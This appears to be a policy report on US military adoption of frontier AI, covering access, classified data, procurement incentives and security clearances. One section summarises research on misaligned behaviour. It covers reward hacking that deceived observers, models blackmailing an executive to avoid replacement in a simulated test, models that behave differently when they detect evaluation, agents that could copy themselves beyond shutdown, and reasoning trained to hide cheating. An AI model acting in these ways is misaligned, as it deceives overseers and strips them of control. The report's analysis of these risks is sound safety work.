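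New models also arrive late. The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 set a target of 30 days between a model's public release and its use by the armed forces (Department of War, 2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks, nearly twice as long. On 9 February, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June it was expected in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026). Staff got it on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

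Even then they could use it only for unclassified work. The models on GenAI.mil are approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security grade for sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That still covers a great deal, because most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork (Fortune, 2026).

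Money can close much of the access gap. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's systems inside data centres approved for classified intelligence, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Better file exports and a more reliable API need only ordinary engineering.

Rules matter as much as resources. Hegseth's strategy created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. But rules can also take away an agency's access to a model, regardless of its computers or budget. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

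Some of the restrictions may be deliberate. Schaeffer suspects that the platform lacks memory for security reasons. An agent that can read an inbox and send messages is more useful, but it can also send the wrong document to the wrong person. The right amount of access depends on how far its users can trust it.

### Fitness

Office workers can use a model over a network, but an enemy will try to jam or cut a combat unit's connections. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides access only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so the armed forces cannot build the model into weapons, sensors or field equipment. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, which aims to develop AI that works with poor communications or none, but the project is at an early stage. Money and engineering can narrow this part of the gap. A smaller model can run on a computer in a vehicle, though it will usually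 be less capable than the largest ones.

Commercial and defence needs also differ on what a model should refuse. A commercial model may decline to explain how a bomb works, which a bomb-disposal team may need to know. The Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract papers that the Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The papers are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for the wording, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed to it.

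Fewer refusals would make a model more compliant, but not more predictable. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines predictability. They argue that until recently the main limit on military use of AI was models' inability to reliably analyse complex intelligence or plan an operation, and that as models improve, the main limit will be whether commanders can trust them.

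The paper separates two reasons for distrust. One is unreliability, where a system has the right goal but sometimes fails to achieve it. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error because people wrote the program's rules. They cannot inspect a frontier model the same way, because its behaviour comes from weights that nobody set by hand and that can number in the trillions.

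A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to run through an obstacle course and reach a coin, which was always at the far right. The agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, which during training had looked the same as learning to find the coin.

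CNAS draws three lessons for military buyers. Tests may miss misalignment if they resemble the system's training. Greater ability can make misalignment more harmful, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them. Errors also tend to add up, because a misaligned logistics program doesn't just waste some supplies, as an imperfect one would, but pushes consistently towards the wrong goal and may work against attempts to correct it.

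Misalignment can also arise when a system finds a way to earn its reward without doing the job. A robot arm being trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded. Frontier models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks and so gives them many chances to learn similar tricks.

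The evidence from frontier models is less clear. In June 2025 Anthropic tested leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. When a model learned both that it faced replacement and that an executive was having an affair, it often resorted to blackmail. CNAS accepts that critics had reason to call the scenarios unrealistic, and that models have behaved better in real use.

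A more serious problem for a buyer is that models can recognise a test. In some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. Newer models have since replaced both versions, so the percentages are out of date, but good behaviour in an obvious test is still weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

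CNAS also argues that commercial training transfers poorly to national security. Developers generally try to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. An intelligence agency needs a model that withholds information from colleagues who lack the right clearance, helps to deceive an enemy and assists in the planned use of force, yet never deceives its own commander. The correct behaviour depends on who is asking and what that person may authorise, which is harder to teach than general honesty. War produces situations that were not in the training data, and enemies try to create them.

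This reasoning is plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that few researchers have tested whether military settings make models misbehave more. By contrast, Hegseth's strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Both positions are too general, because the right trade-off depends on the job. A flawed assistant that fills in travel forms does little harm, but a flawed agent with hacking tools and an internet connection might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer switch it off. CNAS treats this as one of the two gravest cases, along with a model that helps to build its successors and could pass its faults on to them.

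Closing this part of the gap will mainly take research. CNAS wants public funding for work that commercial developers neglect, and test environments that closely imitate real military systems. It also recommends exercises in which a team plays the part of an AI model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would catch it. Agencies should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that they can use one firm's model to check another's.

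Procurement rules could help or do harm. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals an intention to cheat. If agencies reject models whose reasoning reveals this, developers may train models to hide the intention, and the agencies would lose a useful warning.

### Secrets

Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments to limit the damage from any one leak. An analyst with a top-secret clearance may read a top-secret file only if a particular job requires the information, a principle called need-to-know.

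Training a model on secret documents makes it hard to control who can see what they contain. Every document changes the same set of weights, so the finished model does not store files separately and has no built-in record of who may see them. It may repeat a name or a location to anyone who asks in the right way. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, describes the risk in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask an assistant trained on everything for the sources' real names.

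An agency could train a separate model for every combination of compartments. With n compartments there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so ten compartments would require up to 1,023 models and twenty would require up to 1,048,575. The agency could instead train one model per compartment, which would require only ten or twenty models, but none of them could connect facts from different compartments, which is much of what analysts want AI to do.

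The usual way round the problem is to keep the secrets out of the weights altogether. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and German describes how it works for classified material:

1. Software converts the agency's documents into searchable text and stores them in secure libraries, indexed by meaning as well as by keyword.
2. An analyst asks a question, and the system searches only the libraries that this analyst may use.
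3. It passes the relevant passages to a commercial model running on secure servers.
4. The model writes an answer from those passages. Many systems then erase the question and the answer.

The model's weights never change, so it retains nothing that could leak to the next user. But it can draw only on the passages that the search finds. A model trained on thousands of old surveillance reports might detect a pattern that no single passage contains. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the choice a "Catch-22", because a model trained on enough material to do its job also contains too much sensitive information.

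The Pentagon has considered accepting more of that risk. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing an unnamed defence official, that the department was discussing plans to let AI firms train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would go into a data centre approved for secret work, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff with a clearance would see the data only in rare cases. The department would first measure how well the models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite pictures. Earlier contracts had allowed training only for older image-recognition models and on commercially available data.

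Keeping the copy on military networks would make a public leak less likely, but if the whole department shared one model, people could still learn things from it that their clearances did not cover. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, made this point about the plan, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

Money can pay for secure data centres and several separate models. Relaxing need-to-know rules can also shrink the problem, and Hegseth's strategy moves towards this by letting the Pentagon's chief AI office order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Any official who refuses must justify it within seven days. This makes AI more useful, but it also increases what a single spy could take. Only research could remove the conflict, by finding a dependable way to stop a trained model from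 revealing what it has learned to users who should not see it. Until then, retrieval is safer for the most sensitive files, and training makes more sense for material that everyone with access to the model may already see.

### Incentives

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave prototype contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The contract ceiling equalled about 14% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter it signed, and about 1.2% of its revenue in the same quarter a year later.

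Even these percentages make the Pentagon look like a bigger customer than it is, because a ceiling is the most it may spend under a contract and the firm may receive far less. When the Pentagon made OpenAI's award, it committed just under $2 million, or 1% of the maximum. Across the federal government, Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted $7.2 billion of committed funds in AI contracts in 2026, about 8% of the potential $91.8 billion.

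The contract also lasts longer than a quarter. OpenAI's contract ran for two years, according to Biddle. If Anthropic's did too, and the Pentagon spent the full $200 million evenly, Anthropic would receive $25 million a quarter, or about 1.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15% a year later.

A firm in this position has little financial reason to move its best engineers from commercial products to a version that works offline. It also loses little if the customer leaves. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic's models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic's revenue still grew twelvefold over the year, although nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute.

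More money could change this, but the Pentagon would have to pay Anthropic $6.8 billion a year to provide a tenth of the firm's revenue at its late-2026 level. That is about half of what the department requested for all AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026. The government can also use rules to make firms comply, but firms may then decide the work is not worth the trouble.

Revenue isn't the only incentive, however. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were among the firms that signed the May 2026 agreements on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Amazon's cloud division has offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). Credits cost the seller less than cash, but a company probably wouldn't offer them to a customer it didn't want. Firms may expect larger orders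 later, or hope to influence how the government uses and regulates AI.

Commercial customers share some of the Pentagon's needs. Law firms and banks have confidential files that only certain employees may see, and Harding expects millions of business people to face the same problem as the spies. Their spending should produce better retrieval systems whatever the Pentagon does. Few businesses need a model that works under jamming or can tell an authorised deception from an unauthorised one, so commercial spending is less likely to produce these abilities, and public money would make the most difference there.

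### Reasons to keep some distance

Some critics do not want the gap to close completely. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, see the Anthropic dispute as a reminder of Silicon Valley's "outsized role in shaping the conduct of war". They trace the Pentagon's dependence on technology firms to decades of privatising military technology in the United States. In October 2026, they thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Michael argues more narrowly that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model and should have several. Using several suppliers protects the armed forces if one fails or refuses to cooperate, but the Pentagon would still depend on the industry as a whole.

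Closer ties also change what the firms do. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, commented on the prototype contracts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). She was struck that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. A company that sells the Pentagon the same office software it sells everyone else is less involved in targeting decisions than one whose staff adapt a model for that purpose. Some employees object to the work for this reason.

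Delay can also be useful, because it leaves time for testing. Suppose a thorough test of a new model takes 60 days, a new model is released every 30 days, and the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for putting each one into service. Every model would enter service halfway through its test and be replaced on the day the test ended. A system that proposes targets might need a test that long, though an office assistant might not.

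Aaron Estes, the former defence official, would go further and build military AI from the ground up instead of adapting consumer products. Such systems could suit war better, but the Pentagon would lose much of the benefit of private investment, which far exceeds its own AI budget. CNAS would prefer the government to use its position as a customer to influence how commercial developers build and test their models.

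Keeping commercial AI at a distance also causes problems, many of them for ordinary staff. An official who works much faster at home has a reason to take work there, which may include sensitive documents. The official who spoke to DefenseScoop did not admit to doing this, but the temptation grows with the difference in speed. Withholding a spreadsheet function is hardly worth that risk. The case for distance is much stronger for an agent that could search an entire intelligence archive or send orders through a command system.

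## How do AI firms and their staff get security clearances?

An AI firm and its engineers usually both need security clearances before the engineers can install or repair a frontier model on a classified network. A personnel clearance is a government finding that a person may receive classified information, and a facility clearance is the same finding about a company. A facility clearance depends more on who owns and runs the company than on its buildings.

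The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, handles security clearances for most defence contractors and their staff. The main rules are in the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* and the sections that follow it.

### How a person gets a clearance

Engineers cannot apply on their own initiative. The process has six steps:

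1. **Sponsorship.** The employer decides that an engineer needs classified information for a task under a classified contract, and asks for an investigation. It may not build up "a cache of cleared employees" in case work appears later. It can sponsor a recruit who has not started yet, but only after the recruit accepts a written offer.
2. **Application.** The engineer completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on matters such as relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and provides fingerprints and proof of citizenship. The employer's security officer checks that the form is complete, but may not share the answers within the company.
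3. **Investigation.** Investigators search records, mostly by computer, and interview people where necessary. Top Secret access requires a higher tier of investigation than Secret access. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.
4. **Decision.** Officials judge the results against national guidelines. If nothing adverse has turned up, they can grant temporary access before the investigation ends, normally for no more than a year.
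5. **Secrecy agreement.** The engineer signs a non-disclosure agreement with the government in front of a witness. Anyone who refuses gets no access.
6. **Continuous vetting.** Computers keep checking public and government records, and an alert can start a new investigation.

Continuous vetting replaces the old system of reinvestigating each person after a set number of years, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. DCSA stopped those periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the government's quarterly progress report, *Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026).

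An engineer with a clearance can see only the classified material needed for the job, a rule known as need-to-know, and nothing above the level of the employer's own clearance. A person with Top Secret clearance at a firm cleared only for Secret work can read nothing above Secret there. The most sensitive intelligence also requires separate approval from the agency that controls it. An engineer might therefore be allowed to repair a model but not to read the intercepted messages that analysts give it.

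*Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026), submitted to a House committee on DCSA's behalf, reports that the backlog of initial investigations fell 65% to about 100,000 in January 2026, its lowest ever. The agency's workload included 426,400 Secret-level and 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations. The size of the backlog does not show how long individual applicants wait. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* found that most of the data it reviewed from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the process, were too unreliable to measure those waits.

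### How a company gets a clearance

Companies, like individuals, cannot apply for their own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and explain why it needs classified information. Once the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) accepts the sponsorship, the company has to upload its documents between days 10 and 20 and submit background-check requests for key managers by day 45, according to DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025).

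These deadlines apply to the company, but DCSA publishes no average time for its own decision, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers. Citing DCSA figures, the guide reports that the agency returns 67% of the 1,500 to 1,700 packages it handles each year because they are incomplete. The agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025. Processing is free, but the company must pay for the security measures the rules require.

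The company must fill three roles with cleared people: a senior manager, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats (people with authorised access who might steal, leak or sabotage). One person may hold more than one role. DCSA can also require clearances for others with power over the business, including an investor who can veto board decisions, or let the company formally exclude them from classified information.

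DCSA then examines foreign ownership, control or influence. It asks whether a foreign interest could use its power over the company to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. Officials look at foreign shareholders, as well as loans, contracts and income from abroad. They also consider the investor's home government, including its record of spying on the United States.

Foreign money does not automatically disqualify a company. The remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

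| Investor's position | Possible remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies each year that the investor cannot get classified information |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority voice on the board, and the most sensitive secrets usually require a further government finding |
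| Ownership, with others casting its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares, and the company's access has no special limits |

An AI firm could sell a small stake to a foreign state's investment fund and still do classified work. If the fund later gained a board seat, the firm would need stronger safeguards against foreign influence. Firms must report significant changes in ownership, so one that raises money often may have to review its safeguards several times.

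A facility clearance also does not let a company keep classified material in its own offices. The company needs separate approval of its storage and safeguards, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*. Many cleared companies never seek this approval. Jones, citing GAO, says roughly 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40% of the total, have no classified material on site. Their staff can still work with classified material at a government site or another approved site.

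### The problem of the first contract

A company needs a reason to see classified information before anyone can sponsor it for a clearance, but it often cannot find out what the government wants until it has one. Suppose a start-up has software for finding faint radio signals, and the Navy has a classified problem that the software might solve. Because the Navy cannot describe the problem to the start-up, the start-up cannot show that its product would help, and the Navy has no contract to justify sponsoring it.

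An agency can sponsor a company for a clearance before awarding a contract if bidders need classified information to compete. But this helps only once the agency has planned a purchase and decided to share classified information before choosing a winner. According to Jones, DCSA commonly rejects sponsorships because the need for classified access is unclear or because bidders don't need it before the award.

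The largest AI firms can find a sponsor more easily than young companies that make testing tools or specialised software around their models. The Pentagon already knows what the largest firms' models can do and has reason to sponsor their developers. A cleared contractor that wants to build on a model can also sponsor the firm that developed it.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried one solution in a pilot called BRIDGES. It sponsored 19 small companies for clearances before they had won classified work, according to MeriTalk. The companies could use classified rooms and secure networks, and every quarter they met officials who were looking for new products. The clearances ran through September 2026, according to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying organisation. The command was interested in taking over the approach.

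The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has since started its own, similarly named Bridge Program through a *Director Memo* dated 19 August 2026. The programme aims to open shared classified sites across the country within a year, halve cybersecurity approval times, and make products easier to test. It has contracted for commercially owned sites in at least nine states, including California and Texas, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster*. A small company could use one of these sites instead of building its own secure rooms. For now, only companies that already work with DIU can use the services, according to its *Bridge Program* page.

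In September 2026 DIU also announced a plan to hold temporary facility clearances for start-ups. According to *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026), DIU would choose a field of technology and invite companies to share information about their products, such as plans for future versions. It would give those that met its criteria a low-cost prototype contract and sponsor them. DCSA would still investigate each company and could refuse it a clearance. If DCSA approved, DIU would hold the clearance for a fixed period, probably more than a year, during which the company could join classified discussions and look for a larger contract.

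The prototype contract would give the start-up the formal reason for a clearance that it otherwise lacks, but would not guarantee later work. DCSA can end a facility clearance when a company no longer needs classified information, so a start-up that found no customer in time could lose its clearance. DIU would also have to choose the fields before it knew which companies would be useful. Sarah Pearson, who leads the Bridge Program, said the solicitation would appear within weeks.

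### How fast is the rapid process?

DCSA has built a faster process for start-ups with venture capital backing. Blake Moore, the agency's chief operating officer, told the September conference that it had cut the time for a facility clearance by a factor of five to six. He attributed this to working on facility, personnel and infrastructure requirements at the same time instead of one after another, with "technology on top". The published remarks do not include the old or new times in months, or the number of companies.

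To illustrate what the claim would require, suppose that clearing the managers takes 6 months, resolving foreign ownership takes 4 months, and preparing the premises takes 8 months. Done in sequence, the three steps take 18 months. If all three start together, they take 8 months, the length of the longest step, which makes the process 2.25 times as fast (18 ÷ 8).

To be five to six times faster than 18 months, the process would have to finish in 3 to 3.6 months. No step could last longer than that, so DCSA and the company would have to shorten the premises step by 55% to 63%, and shorten the other two steps as well. Whatever the starting figures, running the three steps at the same time can't by itself make the process more than three times faster, because the longest step always takes at least a third of their combined time.

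Moore's claim therefore holds only if the steps are shortened as well as run at the same time. Shared sites could help by sparing companies most of the work on premises. In the example, removing that step altogether would cut the wait from 18 months to 6, making the process three times as fast. Better paperwork could save more time, since most packages are now sent back for correction. But some steps would still have to happen in order. According to Jones, the background check on a manager cannot begin until DCSA has reviewed the company's first documents.

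DCSA also uses AI for "little tiny decisions" in background checks and then passes the results to a person, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. The agency said this had cut parts of the work from months to hours, but did not name the AI systems involved.

Cutting one part of the process from months to hours may save an applicant much less time if an interview or a slow records office is holding up the case. Human review is also an imperfect safeguard. If software wrongly marks a foreign bank account as harmless and shows the reviewer only a summary, the reviewer may never learn of the account. If the software wrongly flags something harmless, it could delay an innocent applicant. Checking a sample of the files that the software passed would show how often it missed a real concern, but DCSA has not published such a test.

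The Pentagon's record with large computer projects also gives some reason for caution. It has been developing a new IT system for background investigations since 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026). After repeated delays, the system was still unfinished in February 2026.

### Cleared engineers at AI firms

No public data show how many employees of frontier AI firms hold clearances. A company is not allowed to use its facility clearance in advertising, but it can advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. Job advertisements can therefore show that a firm wants cleared engineers, but not how many it has.

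Most public detail about AI firms' security clearances comes from Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon over whether the firm was a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. In its complaint of March 2026, Anthropic described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time. According to longform.social, Anthropic also said in the complaint that the government had "consistently provided the security clearances" that Anthropic's staff needed for classified work.

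The government argued that Anthropic's foreign employees were a security risk. According to AIChief, Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, replied in a sworn declaration that the firm's staff go through the government's own clearance vetting. Ramasamy also believed that Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had done development work of this kind. This is one executive's belief about other firms, and Anthropic had an interest in making the claim.

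The declaration also explains why cleared engineers are useful. Ramasamy said Anthropic could not see what government users typed into Claude or update it remotely. The Pentagon had to approve and install any change. The firm told an appeals court much the same, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Anthropic's ordinary support staff therefore could not look at a failed request and send a fix, as they might for a commercial customer. If the request contained classified information, only people with the right clearance could examine it.

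If the Pentagon carries out its plan to let firms train models on classified data, cleared engineers might also see that data in rare cases. A firm could then do most of the engineering with unclassified material and keep a small cleared team for the remaining problems.

### Foreign staff

Clearance rules exclude nearly all non-citizens from classified work. Companies must make "every effort" to keep them out of jobs that may require classified information. A foreign engineer can get a limited authorisation only if they have a rare skill urgently needed for a specific contract and no suitable American is readily available. This authorisation does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government may not release to the engineer's own country. Immigrants who become US citizens can apply for an ordinary clearance.

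The ban on intelligence information matters particularly for frontier AI because searching and summarising intelligence are among its main classified uses. A Canadian researcher who helped design a model could not see how it handled an intelligence report, however well they knew the model's weaknesses.

It is hard to say how much this hinders AI firms, because there is no public figure for the share of their staff who are foreign nationals. The main problem may be whether staff with the right expertise are eligible, rather than how many eligible staff a firm has. A firm with 2,000 technical staff might need only 30 cleared engineers and could easily find that many citizens. It would have more trouble if only three people understood the part of the model that had failed and none of them was American.

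A separate dispute over export controls shows how much the firms depend on foreign staff. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fortune (2026). The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone. The order concerned commercial models, so it went much further than clearance rules, which exclude foreign staff only from classified work.

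OpenAI also objected to the government's approach. The State of AI, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The concern is reasonable, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in raising it. If the most interesting or best-paid work came to require clearances, some foreign researchers might choose a firm or country where they could do it.

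The argument for limiting clearances to citizens is that a foreign state can threaten a foreign employee's relatives at home or appeal to the employee's loyalty. Citizenship is only a rough indicator of that risk, since some citizens spy and many foreigners would not. Firms can vet employees of any nationality themselves, but the government still decides who may see its secrets.

### Divided firms and secrecy

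Clearances can also divide a firm's staff, because only some of them may know about its classified work. Some companies with foreign owners must use distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas for staff who are not US citizens. Even without such measures, a cleared engineer cannot discuss a classified failure with an uncleared colleague in the same team.

If a model misreads a classified message and recommends the wrong target, a cleared engineer may have to reproduce the error with invented, unclassified text before the model's designers can help. If the error appears only with the real message, the designers may never see it. Firms can reduce this problem by getting some of their best researchers cleared, but the ban on keeping a reserve of cleared employees makes that hard to do before a contract requires it.

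A company's board can also be divided between directors with clearance and those without. A director whom the company has formally excluded from classified information still shares responsibility for the business, but has to rely on cleared colleagues to describe what its models do for the military. If the company has promised to forbid certain uses, the people who made that promise may not be able to check whether the company is keeping it. Clearing at least some directors would help, though they still could not tell the rest of the board the details.

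Secrecy also limits what staff can publish. The non-disclosure agreement covers only classified information, so a cleared researcher can still publish work on a commercial model. But the researcher would need the government's permission to publish a paper on how the same model failed in a secret military operation. Nobody has measured how much research goes unpublished for this reason.

Outside critics have even less information. They can test the commercial version of Claude, but they cannot examine the version on a classified network or the tasks that officers give it. The government could clear some independent researchers to examine both. These researchers would have to sign the same agreement. They could then report their findings to officials and members of Congress, but could not publish the classified evidence behind those findings.

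## How do firms and officials inform each other outside contracts?

A firm learns from a contract what one agency wants to buy. Officials also need to know what the next models will be able to do, often long before they can plan a purchase, and firms need to know which of those abilities worry the government. The two sides share this knowledge through advisers, people who work for both, and reports on model tests.

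### Advisers

The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to hear from technology executives and academics. The defence secretary chose the members, and the first chair was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. Members learned how the armed forces bought and wrote software, and told officials how commercial firms did it.

In 2019 the board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant that people could detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The Pentagon adopted the five principles, slightly reworded, in February 2020. The outside advice clearly became policy, but its effect on any weapon is harder to judge.

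Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Members of Congress picked 12 of its 15 commissioners, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one. Schmidt also chaired this commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the government to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress wrote a number of its smaller proposals into law but did not provide the money. From 2013 to 2024, federal agencies awarded AI-related grants worth, in total, about half of what the commission wanted for a single year, though grants are only part of research spending.

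Several commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing to the government, and Schmidt invested in AI companies while chairing a body that called for more spending on AI. Federal law bars part-time government advisers from working on a matter that would affect their own finances, but the rule often doesn't cover advice on broad policy. Defenders of such appointments can answer that almost everyone who understood large-scale AI had worked for a company that built it. That is a good reason to include executives, but a weaker one for letting the same executive chair both bodies.

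Openness limits the harm such conflicts can do. The commission met mostly in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, took it to court. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that it had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings and public records. Outsiders could then compare what members recommended with what their employers sold.

Neither body still exists in its original form. The commission closed in 2021, as planned. In April 2025 the Pentagon under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of its advisory committees, much as his predecessor Lloyd Austin had done in 2021. In early 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Because the secretary can remove advisers at any time, they are badly placed to criticise the secretary's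 plans, whichever party is in power.

AI firms have meanwhile recruited advisers of their own from the security world. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA until four months earlier, to its board. He has a vote on how the company is run, and he also joined the committee that oversees the safety and security of its models. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security and public sector advisory council, which can only advise the company. Its members include Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester.

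Here the firm chooses the participants and probably learns more than the government does. Former officials are not allowed to reveal secrets, but they can explain how an agency makes decisions and whom to call. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover them because they advise a company, so there are no public minutes. There is also no public evidence that either appointment changed a decision. Anthropic's council did not prevent the firm's dispute with the Pentagon, which became public about six months after the council began. Anthropic may have heard good advice and accepted the risk, so the dispute is poor evidence against the council.

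Officials still in government may go easy on a firm that could later employ them. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old departments for a year or two after they leave, but it does not stop them from advising a company on its own plans.

### People who cross over

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army chose the four and expected each to serve about 120 hours a year.

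The Army gets advice from people who run large engineering teams. The executives see the Army's problems from inside, and that knowledge may be worth more to their employers than a reserve officer's pay is to the executives. At the time, all three companies that still employed a member sold to the military or were seeking to. The Army said the officers would not work on purchases from their own firms or pass information to them. Such a rule can stop an executive from recommending a product, but the executive will still know which problem the generals most want solved. The Army could reduce this risk by publishing the projects each officer works on and the decisions each stays out of. So far, there is little public evidence of what the detachment has changed.

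The memorandum NSPM-11 would bring in outsiders on a larger scale. In section 5(b), the White House told the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems when needed. Section 5(c) requires the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary to create a curriculum that teaches government staff to use AI within the rules and keeps them informed about what frontier models can and cannot do.

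Both tasks were due by 3 October 2026, but the curriculum was more demanding because it had to be developed and put into use. The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts" towards a reserve, so a planning meeting might have been enough. By early December there was no public sign of a working reserve or a finished curriculum.

The design of the reserve matters more than its start date. Section 5(b) does not settle whether members would keep their company jobs, who would select them or what they would have to disclose. Members who kept their jobs would give officials current knowledge but would have the same kind of conflicts of interest as Detachment 201. Retired engineers and academics would have fewer conflicts but might know less about unreleased models. The curriculum could reduce the need for either group, because officials who understand the technology can better judge what a firm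 tells them.

*AI Forge*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes a January 2026 workshop that brought together eight unnamed leading frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of research problems that matter for national security but offer companies no immediate profit. University teams propose projects on these problems through a programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The teams get access to powerful models and computers that they could not otherwise afford.

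The list has 15 problems in three fields: understanding why a model behaves as it does, making it act as its operator intends, and making it resist attack. One problem is how to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internal workings. A solution would help an agency whose supplier keeps the weights secret. Another is how to build secure enclosures in which an agent can work across several levels of classification without carrying information from one to another.

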